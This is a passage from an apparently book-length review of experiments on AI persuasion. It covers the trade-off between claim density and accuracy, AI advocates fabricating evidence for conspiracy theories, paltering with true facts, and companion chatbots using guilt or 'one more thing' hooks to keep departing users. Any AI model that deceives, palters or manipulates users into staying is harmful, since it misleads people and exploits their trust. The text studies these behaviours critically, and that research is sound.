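Someone who changes their mind after hearing 37 factual claims may have learned something or may have lost track, and the measured persuasive effect is the same either way. The change counts as reasoned persuasion only if the claims are true and relevant to the conclusion, and the listener changes their mind because of that relevance. An AI advocate can fail to meet any of these conditions and still be measured as persuasive in an experiment.

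### Why more claims persuade more

Making more claims could persuade people better because each adds a little weight, because at least one is more likely to suit the listener, or because listeners take the number itself as a sign of a strong case. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, another version of the paper on the contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Not all of the explanations would make the listener's change of mind a reasoned one.

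A listener should give each claim its own weight, provided the claims are independent. In the loan case, "You'd have £5,000 left", "That's two and a half months' expenses" and "You couldn't cover three months without a job" all follow from one fact about the user's savings, so a listener who weighs each separately counts that fact three times.

If persuasion depends on one claim suiting the listener, a longer list of claims is more likely to persuade. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of suiting the listener, the chance that at least one of n claims does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 19% for four claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. The resulting change of mind is reasoned if the claim is a good reason for that listener, as when a user whose job is at risk learns how long £5,000 would last. But the researchers refer to the arguments a person is most receptive to, and people can be very receptive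 to a bad argument that suits their prejudices.

Listeners who are persuaded by the number of arguments alone are taking the peripheral route, so this isn't reasoned persuasion even if every claim is true. Counting arguments is sensible when arguments are hard to find, because a person who can cite a dozen relevant facts has probably studied the subject. But an LLM can write a dozen arguments for either side in seconds, so their number is almost no evidence that its case is strong.

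The evidence is mixed on whether models persuade mainly by finding the right claim for each listener. If they did, information about the listener should have helped them a great deal, but it added only 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments. On the other hand, the effects in the 2026 contests rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from four claims to 12 added about as much as going from 12 to 36. A search for one fitting claim would produce diminishing returns like these, but so would readers skimming long messages.

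An experiment with 300-word messages could separate the explanations if it varied the kind of claims as well as their number. Participants would first say which consideration matters most to them on some policy, such as cost, fairness or safety. Independent raters would have sorted a pool of true claims into strong and weak reasons. A computer would then assign each participant one of four messages, and the explanations predict different results:

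| Message | If claims add up | If one claim has to fit | If the number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 strong claims, picked at random | Small effect | Small effect | Small effect |
| 12 strong claims, picked at random | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| 4 strong claims about the participant's main concern | Small effect | Large effect | Small effect |
| 12 weak claims | Small effect | Small effect | Large effect |

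Different explanations could hold for different people, so the researchers would also need to ask participants how much they care about the policy. A cue should work mainly on those who care little about it.

### More persuasive models were less accurate

Claim density includes false claims as well as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate. These results are respectable for models instructed to persuade, though 50 is a low threshold.

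The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Under the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell under the same prompt, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Reward modelling, which uses a second model to pick the most persuasive reply, made the open-source models more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and had no detectable effect on persuasion. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower.

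False claims might persuade better than true ones, or a model that has to produce many claims might run out of accurate facts to use. The researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference within the range of chance. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also didn't predict extra persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making so many claims.

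The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, across all conditions. Listeners in the selected conversations therefore heard roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7.

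### Listeners rarely notice false claims

In the contests with human experts, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect (R²), compared with 89% for the number of all claims. If listeners had given weight only to true claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. The comparison is not decisive, because it includes only 13 groups of persuaders and the two counts tend to rise together.

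Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how far participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up" and the share of its claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants could hardly have done better in the time they had, because checking one statistic about immigration can take several minutes and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

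People therefore respond to what looks like evidence but cannot tell which of it is sound. The conspiracy dialogues described earlier lost their effect when the AI had to argue without counterevidence, so the apparent reasons do matter to listeners. But whether those reasons are true depends on whoever builds and instructs the system.

Accuracy varies widely between models. In the contests, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, newer and larger models weren't reliably more accurate. Fact-checking in one study found more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims to be more inaccurate than accurate, about the same share as for a far smaller Llama model. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years before GPT-4.5.

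### Dialogues that raise belief in conspiracy theories

Aristotle claimed that true things are easier to prove and to believe, which experiments can test. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A computer then assigned each person an AI advocate that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

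In the first experiment, participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with GPT-4o. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. For both versions, the difference between the two effects was indistinguishable from chance, so arguing for the truth gave no detectable advantage on average. The researchers used no control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief after unrelated conversations. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

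Participants in these two experiments rated the pro-conspiracy AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial. But when the researchers pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the AI had followed its instructions, participants had rated the AI that argued against the theory more favourably, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The third experiment again used the standard GPT-4o, this time with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't try to. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and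 belief fell by 14.4 points in this 15% of conversations.

Truthfulness reduced the advocate's persuasiveness much more here than in the political experiments, where the instruction to fabricate made no difference. The topics may explain this. Most policies have real considerations on both sides, so an advocate seldom needs to make any up, but an honest advocate for a false theory soon runs short of facts that support it.

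The fourth experiment gave newer models permission to invent evidence. The results for those with instructions to promote a theory were as follows:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

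GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. Among the three models that complied, Claude had the lowest share of false claims and raised belief the most, which is another hint that lying isn't what persuades people. The person prompting the models had allowed them to lie, so the table doesn't show how often they mislead a user who simply asks for advice.

All participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI had probably misled them, and they talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. That is encouraging, but people misled by a real propagandist wouldn't be sent a correction by that propagandist five minutes later. Participants were also no more able to check the second AI's claims than the first's.

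### Misleading people with true facts

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when it had to be truthful, and the false claims it still made don't seem to explain this. In the quarter of its pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this technique of using true statements to create a false impression "paltering". An advocate can stress suggestive facts, omit their context, or put two of them side by side so that the listener infers a connection.

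In the loan case, suppose the friend offers 6% interest, the user's savings account pays 4%, and one loan in five to restaurants like this is never repaid. An advocate for the loan could write: "You'd earn £600 over the year instead of £400. Your friend ran a café for six years and has repaid every loan so far." Each statement is true. But an 80% chance of gaining £600 and a 20% chance of losing £10,000 come out, on average, at a loss:

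0.8 × £600 − 0.2 × £10,000 = −£1,520

The savings account would have paid £400 with no such risk.

A fact-checker checking each claim in this reply would find nothing wrong. The reply leaves out the risk, so correcting it requires adding a sentence rather than deleting false claims. Accuracy figures such as the 81% above therefore don't measure one-sidedness. The political experiments made one-sidedness part of the task by requiring the models to argue for a set position.

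Advisers also have to leave facts out to keep their replies short enough to read. They are at fault when they choose facts because they favour a conclusion, rather than because they could change the right answer for this user. Courts tolerate one-sided selection by barristers because the other side has a barrister as well, but someone who consults one chatbot about a loan usually hears no opposing case.

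### What people would have heard otherwise

Imperfect AI arguments might still leave people better informed than they would otherwise be. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much existing political advocacy is also selective or misleading. If a voter's alternative is a leaflet with three slogans, a conversation containing 15 true claims and six or seven false ones could be an improvement. Whether it is depends on which model the campaign uses and whether the voter can take in so much at once. It also depends on the conversation replacing the leaflet. If the voter would otherwise have heard no advocacy, the false claims do not replace anything worse.

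The conspiracy experiments give this more hopeful view some support. In the first, arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. In the fourth, participants wrote mock social media posts and said whether they would share them. After hearing the case against a theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Hearing the case for a theory from Claude, Grok or Gemini raised the share willing to post in its favour by 4 to 9 points, though each of these rises could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory instead, that share fell by 20.8 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to believe, although no participant actually published a post.

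Ordinary chatbots, which are closer to advisers, also do fairly well at resisting propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. They did better than traditional search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

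Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asks chatbots neutrally worded questions about claims it is about to publish on, and it found multiple errors in their answers. Grok, for example, mistook an AI-generated image of burning ambulances for a real scene from an arson attack in London. Full Fact's questions often concern breaking news, where reliable reports are scarce, so its findings are compatible with NPR's more reassuring ones.

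A voter who can talk to a campaign's AI advocate can usually put the same question to an ordinary chatbot, which has no instructions to persuade them. The advocate's claims may compare well with those in a leaflet, but the advocate may still be a worse source than the chatbot.

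## What emotional appeal adds to an argument

An emotional appeal works by arousing a feeling, which it can do without emotional words. The plain sentence "You'd be the one who told him no" could make the user with £15,000 in savings feel guilty enough to lend the money after all.

Warmth, storytelling and upsetting facts are easy to confuse with emotional appeal. Warmth is a friendly, caring manner of speaking. A system can explain interest rates warmly without arousing any feeling about the loan, and it can frighten the user in a cold tone. A story can carry any kind of appeal. One about a cousin's failed café may serve as an example, in Aristotle's sense, of how such loans turn out, make the user dread the outcome, or do both. A fact such as "one restaurant owner in five never repays a loan like this" may well upset the user, but it is a reason against lending even for someone who feels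 nothing. "Picture your friend crossing the street to avoid you" gives hardly any new information, so most of its force has to come from the feeling it arouses.

### When an emotion fits the facts

An emotion can fit or fail to fit the thing it is about. Fear fits a danger and, on Aristotle's account, anger fits an undeserved slight. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a burning house, which people have good reason to fear. If the house isn't burning, the fear doesn't fit, even if it is sincere.

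The strength of the feeling also matters. If someone has a one-in-five chance of losing two-thirds of their savings on a loan, some fear is appropriate. A reply that describes the loss so vividly that it seems certain arouses more fear than the facts support, even if every sentence in it is true. Once the user mentions that they also have £200,000 in their pension, the frightening description no longer fits their situation, and an adviser should stop using it.

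A fitting emotion can still support the wrong conclusion. Suppose the friend has been out of work for a year. Pity fits his situation, which is a reason to help him but not a reason to expect the restaurant to make money. "He's had a terrible year, so this restaurant is bound to succeed" is a bad argument because the premise is irrelevant to the conclusion, and it would be just as bad if nobody pitied him. An emotional appeal is therefore not a fallacy in itself. Some computer scientists who study fallacies count it as one, but Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that people can have sufficient reasons for an emotion.

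An emotion can fit a situation without helping people reason about it. Someone with good reason to be afraid may still run towards a blocked exit. Chen and colleagues cite work by Isabelle Blanchette in which emotional content made people worse at reasoning with "if-then" statements, and later work in which emotion sometimes helped when it was relevant to the problem.

### Emotional wording makes bad arguments harder to diagnose

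Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that labelled the Reddit replies) tested the effect of using LLMs to add emotion to fallacious arguments. They took short, human-written arguments from educational websites about fallacies. The arguments contained five types of error: generalising from too few cases, attacking the person, appealing to popularity, mistaking a correlation for a cause, and assuming the conclusion. LLMs then rewrote them to arouse anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise, with instructions to leave the reasoning unchanged.

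One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. The emotional version had an extra sentence asking the reader to imagine ferrets darting playfully around the room. Other versions included a personal story or loaded words, as in "Being sadly overweight leads to a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan". In a preliminary check of eight models, the rewriting made 94% of the arguments more emotional and preserved the faulty reasoning in 89%. The researchers then dropped the rewriting method that most often changed the reasoning and kept the best model from each of four families.

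The main study used 200 original arguments and 800 emotional versions, all of them fallacious. Three people judged each one, naming the fallacy if they saw any, the emotion they felt most strongly and how convincing they found the argument. They called about 91% of the originals fallacious, but only about 86% of the emotional versions, so accuracy fell by five percentage points, or 5.5% of its original level.

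Emotion did more damage when people had to say which fallacy an argument contained. Here the researchers used F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a reader's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the arguments with a given fallacy that the reader catches. Suppose 40 arguments are circular, and a reader calls 30 arguments circular and is right about 20 of them. Precision is 20/30, or 0.67, and recall is 20/40, or 0.50:

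F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

Averaged over the categories, F1 was 0.563 for the originals and about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative fall of 14.5%.

Yet the emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Most ratings were 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, so these arguments may have been too weak for emotion to help. Loaded words made the fallacies harder to identify while making the arguments, if anything, slightly less convincing. Chen and colleagues suggest that loaded words obscure an argument because they are spread through it, whereas an added sentence leaves the original visible. That explanation is shaky because, although loaded words lowered F1 the most with three of the four models, storytelling lowered it just as much on average across all four.

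Performance varied widely with the emotion people reported. F1 was 0.528 when they felt enjoyment, 0.437 when they felt nothing, 0.337 when they felt sadness and 0.283 when they felt fear. People also found arguments more convincing when they felt enjoyment, sadness or fear, and less convincing when they felt anger or disgust. But the researchers couldn't assign emotions to people, so the emotions may have been an effect rather than a cause. For example, a reader who misses the flaw in an argument about some danger has more reason to fear that danger.

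The emotion labels are also unreliable. Readers' agreement on which emotion they felt was hardly better than chance (Cohen's kappa from −0.005 to 0.139). People can feel different things about the same text, so the low agreement partly reflects real differences between readers and not only measurement error. Still, knowing that a model was instructed to arouse fear does little to predict who will be afraid. Readers reported no emotion for about half of the arguments.

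Earlier studies that Chen and colleagues review reached different conclusions about which emotions persuade. One used GPT-4o to add or remove emotion and found no effect on convincingness in more than half of cases, consistent with the tiny average effect here. Another found that arguments were less convincing when they aroused negative emotions. The findings may conflict because negative emotions were treated as one group. In the 2025 experiment, anger and disgust were associated with lower ratings, while fear and sadness were associated with higher ones.

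Emotion may have made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad, or it may have made them more lenient towards every argument, in which case they would also have rejected fewer sound ones. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it included no sound arguments. The texts all argued for fixed conclusions, as an advocate would, but the finding also matters for systems that give advice. If such a system makes an honest mistake in its reasoning, emotional language could make the mistake harder to find.

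### How models write when asked for emotion

Asking a model for emotional persuasion changes other aspects of its writing as well as the emotion. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to change someone's mind about subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and climate change. The prompts requested emotional arguments, rational arguments or arguments of no specified kind. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The study analysed the models' language but did not measure its effect on readers.

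A program measured the share of words in categories such as sadness, anxiety and causation. Texts written under the emotional instruction contained more words for anxiety and sadness, and also more words that the program classifies as signs of thinking. From the thinking words, the researchers conclude that emotional prompts can still produce complex rational arguments. Word counts are weak evidence for this, because a sentence like "Think how you'd feel if you knew you could have helped" contains several thinking words but no argument. Words about causes, which are closer to actual reasoning, were less common under the emotional instruction for most models. The rational texts contained more words for anger than the emotional ones.

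Four researchers also checked 517 of the texts for six techniques of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The rational texts relied more on authority, such as scientists and institutions. The emotional texts more often cited other people's agreement, presented the speaker as likable, or appealed to the reader's wish to stay consistent with earlier commitments. An experiment that compares an "emotional" prompt with a "rational" one therefore also varies how often the text cites experts or popular agreement, so if one version persuades better, emotion may not be the reason.

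### Fear appeals and what to do about the threat

Decades of research on human-written fear appeals give a rough baseline for how much an appeal to one emotion can persuade people. A fear appeal describes the harm that will come to people who don't follow a recommendation, and most of those tested concern health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Since d is measured in standard deviations, the effect would be about 7 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) counted only intentions and behaviour and found an effect of 0.31.

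Frightening people could also backfire. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts 1953 research by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who described audiences that stopped paying attention, became hostile to the speaker or forgot the message. A later theory, the extended parallel process model, predicts when this will happen. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains, people who see a workable response to a threat try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who see none try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or telling themselves the threat is small.

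The evidence supports a weaker version of this theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals persuaded less when they didn't tell people what they could do, but found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

Bigsby and Albarracín distinguished two kinds of information in fear appeals about the recommended action. The first is that the action works, for instance that a vaccine prevents tetanus. Fear appeals with this information had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The second is that the audience can do it, as in "It'll be easy, don't worry". This made no detectable difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without). But the comparison is mostly between different studies, and only one study in their collection varied the two kinds of information independently, so the result doesn't establish that encouragement is useless.

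In the loan case, a warning that the user could lose both the money and the friendship should persuade better if the system adds, "Give him £2,000 as a present instead, and there will be no debt to quarrel over." The addition is also good advice, because it gives a frightened user an option they can judge for themselves.

It is harder to say how much of the effect in these studies comes from fear. The comparison groups received a milder message, one that wasn't a fear appeal, or no message at all, so people in the fear group often also learned more about the danger. Only 71 of the 248 studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis measured whether anyone was afraid. Evidence about behaviour can also be limited. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions.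 Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

The health studies and the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues compare emotional appeals with different alternatives. Health researchers usually compare a frightening message with a weaker one or with no message, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared each strategy with other persuasive conversations by the same models. In their experiments, asking an AI advocate for facts worked better than asking it for stories, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no assigned strategy. These findings need not contradict the health research, because an emotional message can easily be more persuasive than no message but less persuasive than a factual one. A health campaign can also offer people a way to escape the danger, which an argument about tax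 policy usually can't. The ranking of strategies may change again when the aim is an action such as signing a petition.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps are chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Many earn money from advertising and subscriptions, so their makers benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. An app that tries to keep a departing user is advocating for staying, even if it gave helpful advice a minute earlier.

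The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with an app's chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times for each of six apps. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for tactics such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, that the chatbot would suffer, or that the user was about to miss something. They found such tactics in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish; including it would lower the average to 31%. The audit can't establish whether the companies told their chatbots to use these tactics or the models learned them in training.

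To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then send it a farewell. A computer assigned each person one of six replies, five of them taken from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The control reply in that experiment was more neutral.

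| Jessie's reply | Time stayed (seconds) | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye (control) | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
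| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) repeats the paper's claim that engagement increased up to 14-fold. That multiple is large because people in the control group did almost nothing after saying goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

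Most of the people who wrote back had not changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 of these conversations, and in 75% the person said again that they were going. In 43% the person was polite, but some people were not, including one who wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Questionnaires afterwards suggested that curiosity explained why people stayed to hear "one more thing", while anger explained some of the messages that followed the other replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the increase.

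The result for guilt may not apply to people who have used a companion every day for a year, because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that "one more thing" worked just as well after five minutes as after 15, but it didn't test the pleading reply. Guilt about leaving would be warranted only if leaving harmed the chatbot, and the plea was no evidence of harm, because the researchers had chosen it in advance and sent it to everyone in the group. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a discussion with De Freitas and other researchers, traces such pleas back to the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that prompted its owner to look after it.

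Commercial pressure may lead companies to drop only the clumsier tactics. People said that pleading and grabbing would make them more likely to abandon the app. They did not say this of the "one more thing" hint, though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. These are stated intentions about a fictional app, but a company that tracked both engagement and complaints would have good reason to keep the hint. A general-purpose assistant could also use it, by ending its answer about the loan with "There's one mistake nearly everyone makes when lending to friends. Want to know what it is?" An assistant that knows of such a mistake should include it in the answer.

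## Changing an opinion and prompting an action

The companion apps' replies kept people chatting without changing their minds about leaving. Other times, an argument convinces someone who then does not act on it. Researchers who recorded only opinions would miss the apps' effect on behavior, and would count the argument as a success even though it prompted no action.

People who study politics therefore separate persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing what people think, from mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act. Suppose the user with £15,000 has decided against the loan but has avoided the friend for two weeks. Another fact about failed restaurants won't help, but suggesting a call on Saturday morning, before the friend signs the lease, might.

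In a hypothetical group of 100 people who haven't signed a petition, 40 support it and 60 are unconvinced. One advocate raises each unconvinced person's support by one point on a seven-point scale, so the group's mean rises by 0.6, but nobody signs. Another changes no opinions but gets 15 of the supporters to sign. The first advocate did better by a measure of attitudes, but the second would be more useful to a campaign that needs signatures.

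Stated intentions fall between opinions and actions. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in ten people in the Canadian and Polish election experiments, and one in 25 in the American one, changed which candidate they said they would vote for. David Rand, a senior author of the research, added that voting intentions aren't votes.

### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions. The first ran in September 2025 with 8,000 UK adults and the second in March 2026 with 9,950. Some took part in both, so there were 14,779 different people in total. Each person rated their support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as the voting system and the treatment of sows, and then talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. In most conversations,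 the model was instructed to persuade the person to sign the petition without revealing that aim. About a fifth of people were in a control group and discussed a neutral topic, such as fluoride or recycling.

Everyone could then sign the petition. To do so, they had to go to a separate page, enter their first name, surname and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

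The advocate raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used some newer models, two new petitions and prompts aimed at getting people to act. Better prompts can't explain the whole difference between the experiments, because an instruction to give facts about the issue raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16.2 in the second.

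Support for the petitions changed less than signing did. In the second experiment, support rose by 0.15 standard deviations, while the effect on signing was at least 0.39 standard deviations. That minimum is the effect of 0.197 divided by 0.5, the largest standard deviation a yes-or-no outcome can have.

The first experiment also measured money and effort. People who had met the advocate gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus to the organisation, about 8 pence on average. They also clicked a screen 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, to earn money for it, though this effect was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. These effects are modest, but the advocates were asking for signatures, not money.

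### Opinions and signatures moved separately

The advocates' effect on support was only weakly correlated with their effect on signing, so researchers could not reliably infer signing from changes in opinion. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of persuasive prompt, and 0.18 across the eight conditions of the second, which each used a different strategy.

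With so few conditions, a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The standard formula gives 95% intervals for the correlation of about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Chance error in each condition's estimate also pulls the correlation towards zero. The researchers are right that they found no evidence of a correlation, but they also call the effects "uncorrelated" in a heading, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

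The random assignment of prompts gives better evidence. In the first experiment, prompts with an instruction to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, while other prompts raised it by 0.07. Signing rose by 12 points with the factual instruction and 13 without it. Attitudes changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but people in those conditions were no more likely to sign (−0.15 and −0.16).

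Attitudes also moved mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. That alone could leave the two averages unrelated. Supporters have less room to move up a seven-point scale, but a check by the researchers suggested that this didn't explain the pattern.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second experiment compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants. All the models using them were advocates.

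| Strategy | What the instruction asked the model to do | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any of the strategies below, or none | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
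| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

The average for all eight groups was 19.7 points, so if the groups were the same size, the four strategies with a range must average about 19. Emotional activation therefore beat facts about the issue by at most 4.4 points.

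With 1,000 people per strategy, the standard error of the difference between two strategies can be as high as √(0.5²/1000 + 0.5²/1000), or 2.2 percentage points, so the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could easily be chance. Its 7.5-point lead over issue information is harder to attribute to chance, and a joint test found that the eight strategies were not all equally effective (p = 0.002).

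Even so, the weakest strategy had about two-thirds the effect of the strongest. Effects on support varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and providing issue information was among the most effective strategies. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle to prompting action may be getting people to join the conversation, rather than choosing the right rhetoric.

The set-up may also have made one strategy, planning when and where to act, less effective. Such plans should be most useful to people who would otherwise forget to act or put it off, but here the petition appeared as soon as the conversation ended.

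### Giving away a bonus

In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' contests between AI and human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers asked participants to donate to Save the Children. Other participants talked to an AI about a non-political topic. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

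Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 points more of their bonus.

The study does not show whether the facts about what donations achieve were responsible for the result, because no group talked to Claude with a different instruction, such as to describe the problems that children face. The researchers also did not slow Claude down to human speed, a change that had removed the AI's lead over debaters when the aim was to change opinions.

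Participants also rated how much their partner used each of the seven strategies in the table, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. The largest gaps were in planning (15.0 points) and commitment (12.6). The gap was smaller for impact information (10.3), which Claude's instructions had asked for. People who feel convinced may simply rate their partner higher on everything.

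About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation. That is discouraging for a charity that wants regular donors. It matters less for a single act than for an opinion, which has to last until the person acts on it. The charity keeps the first 21 pence, and a signature still counts after the signer loses interest.

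### Reasons to agree and reasons to act

Reasoned argument can use facts about an issue or facts about what an action achieves, and these support different conclusions. "A sow in a farrowing crate can't turn round" is a reason to think that something is wrong, while "the last petition like this got the plan dropped", if true, is a reason to think that signing is worth a minute. If someone already hates the crates but thinks petitions are useless, more facts about sows will give them little further reason to sign. In the loan case, "one loan in five is never repaid" bears on whether to lend, while "if you tell him by Friday, he can still apply to the bank" bears on whether to speak now.

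This explains how a well-informed supporter can fail to sign. The experiments don't show that facts about impact are much better than facts about the issue at getting such a supporter to sign, since the advantage was at most 4.4 points.

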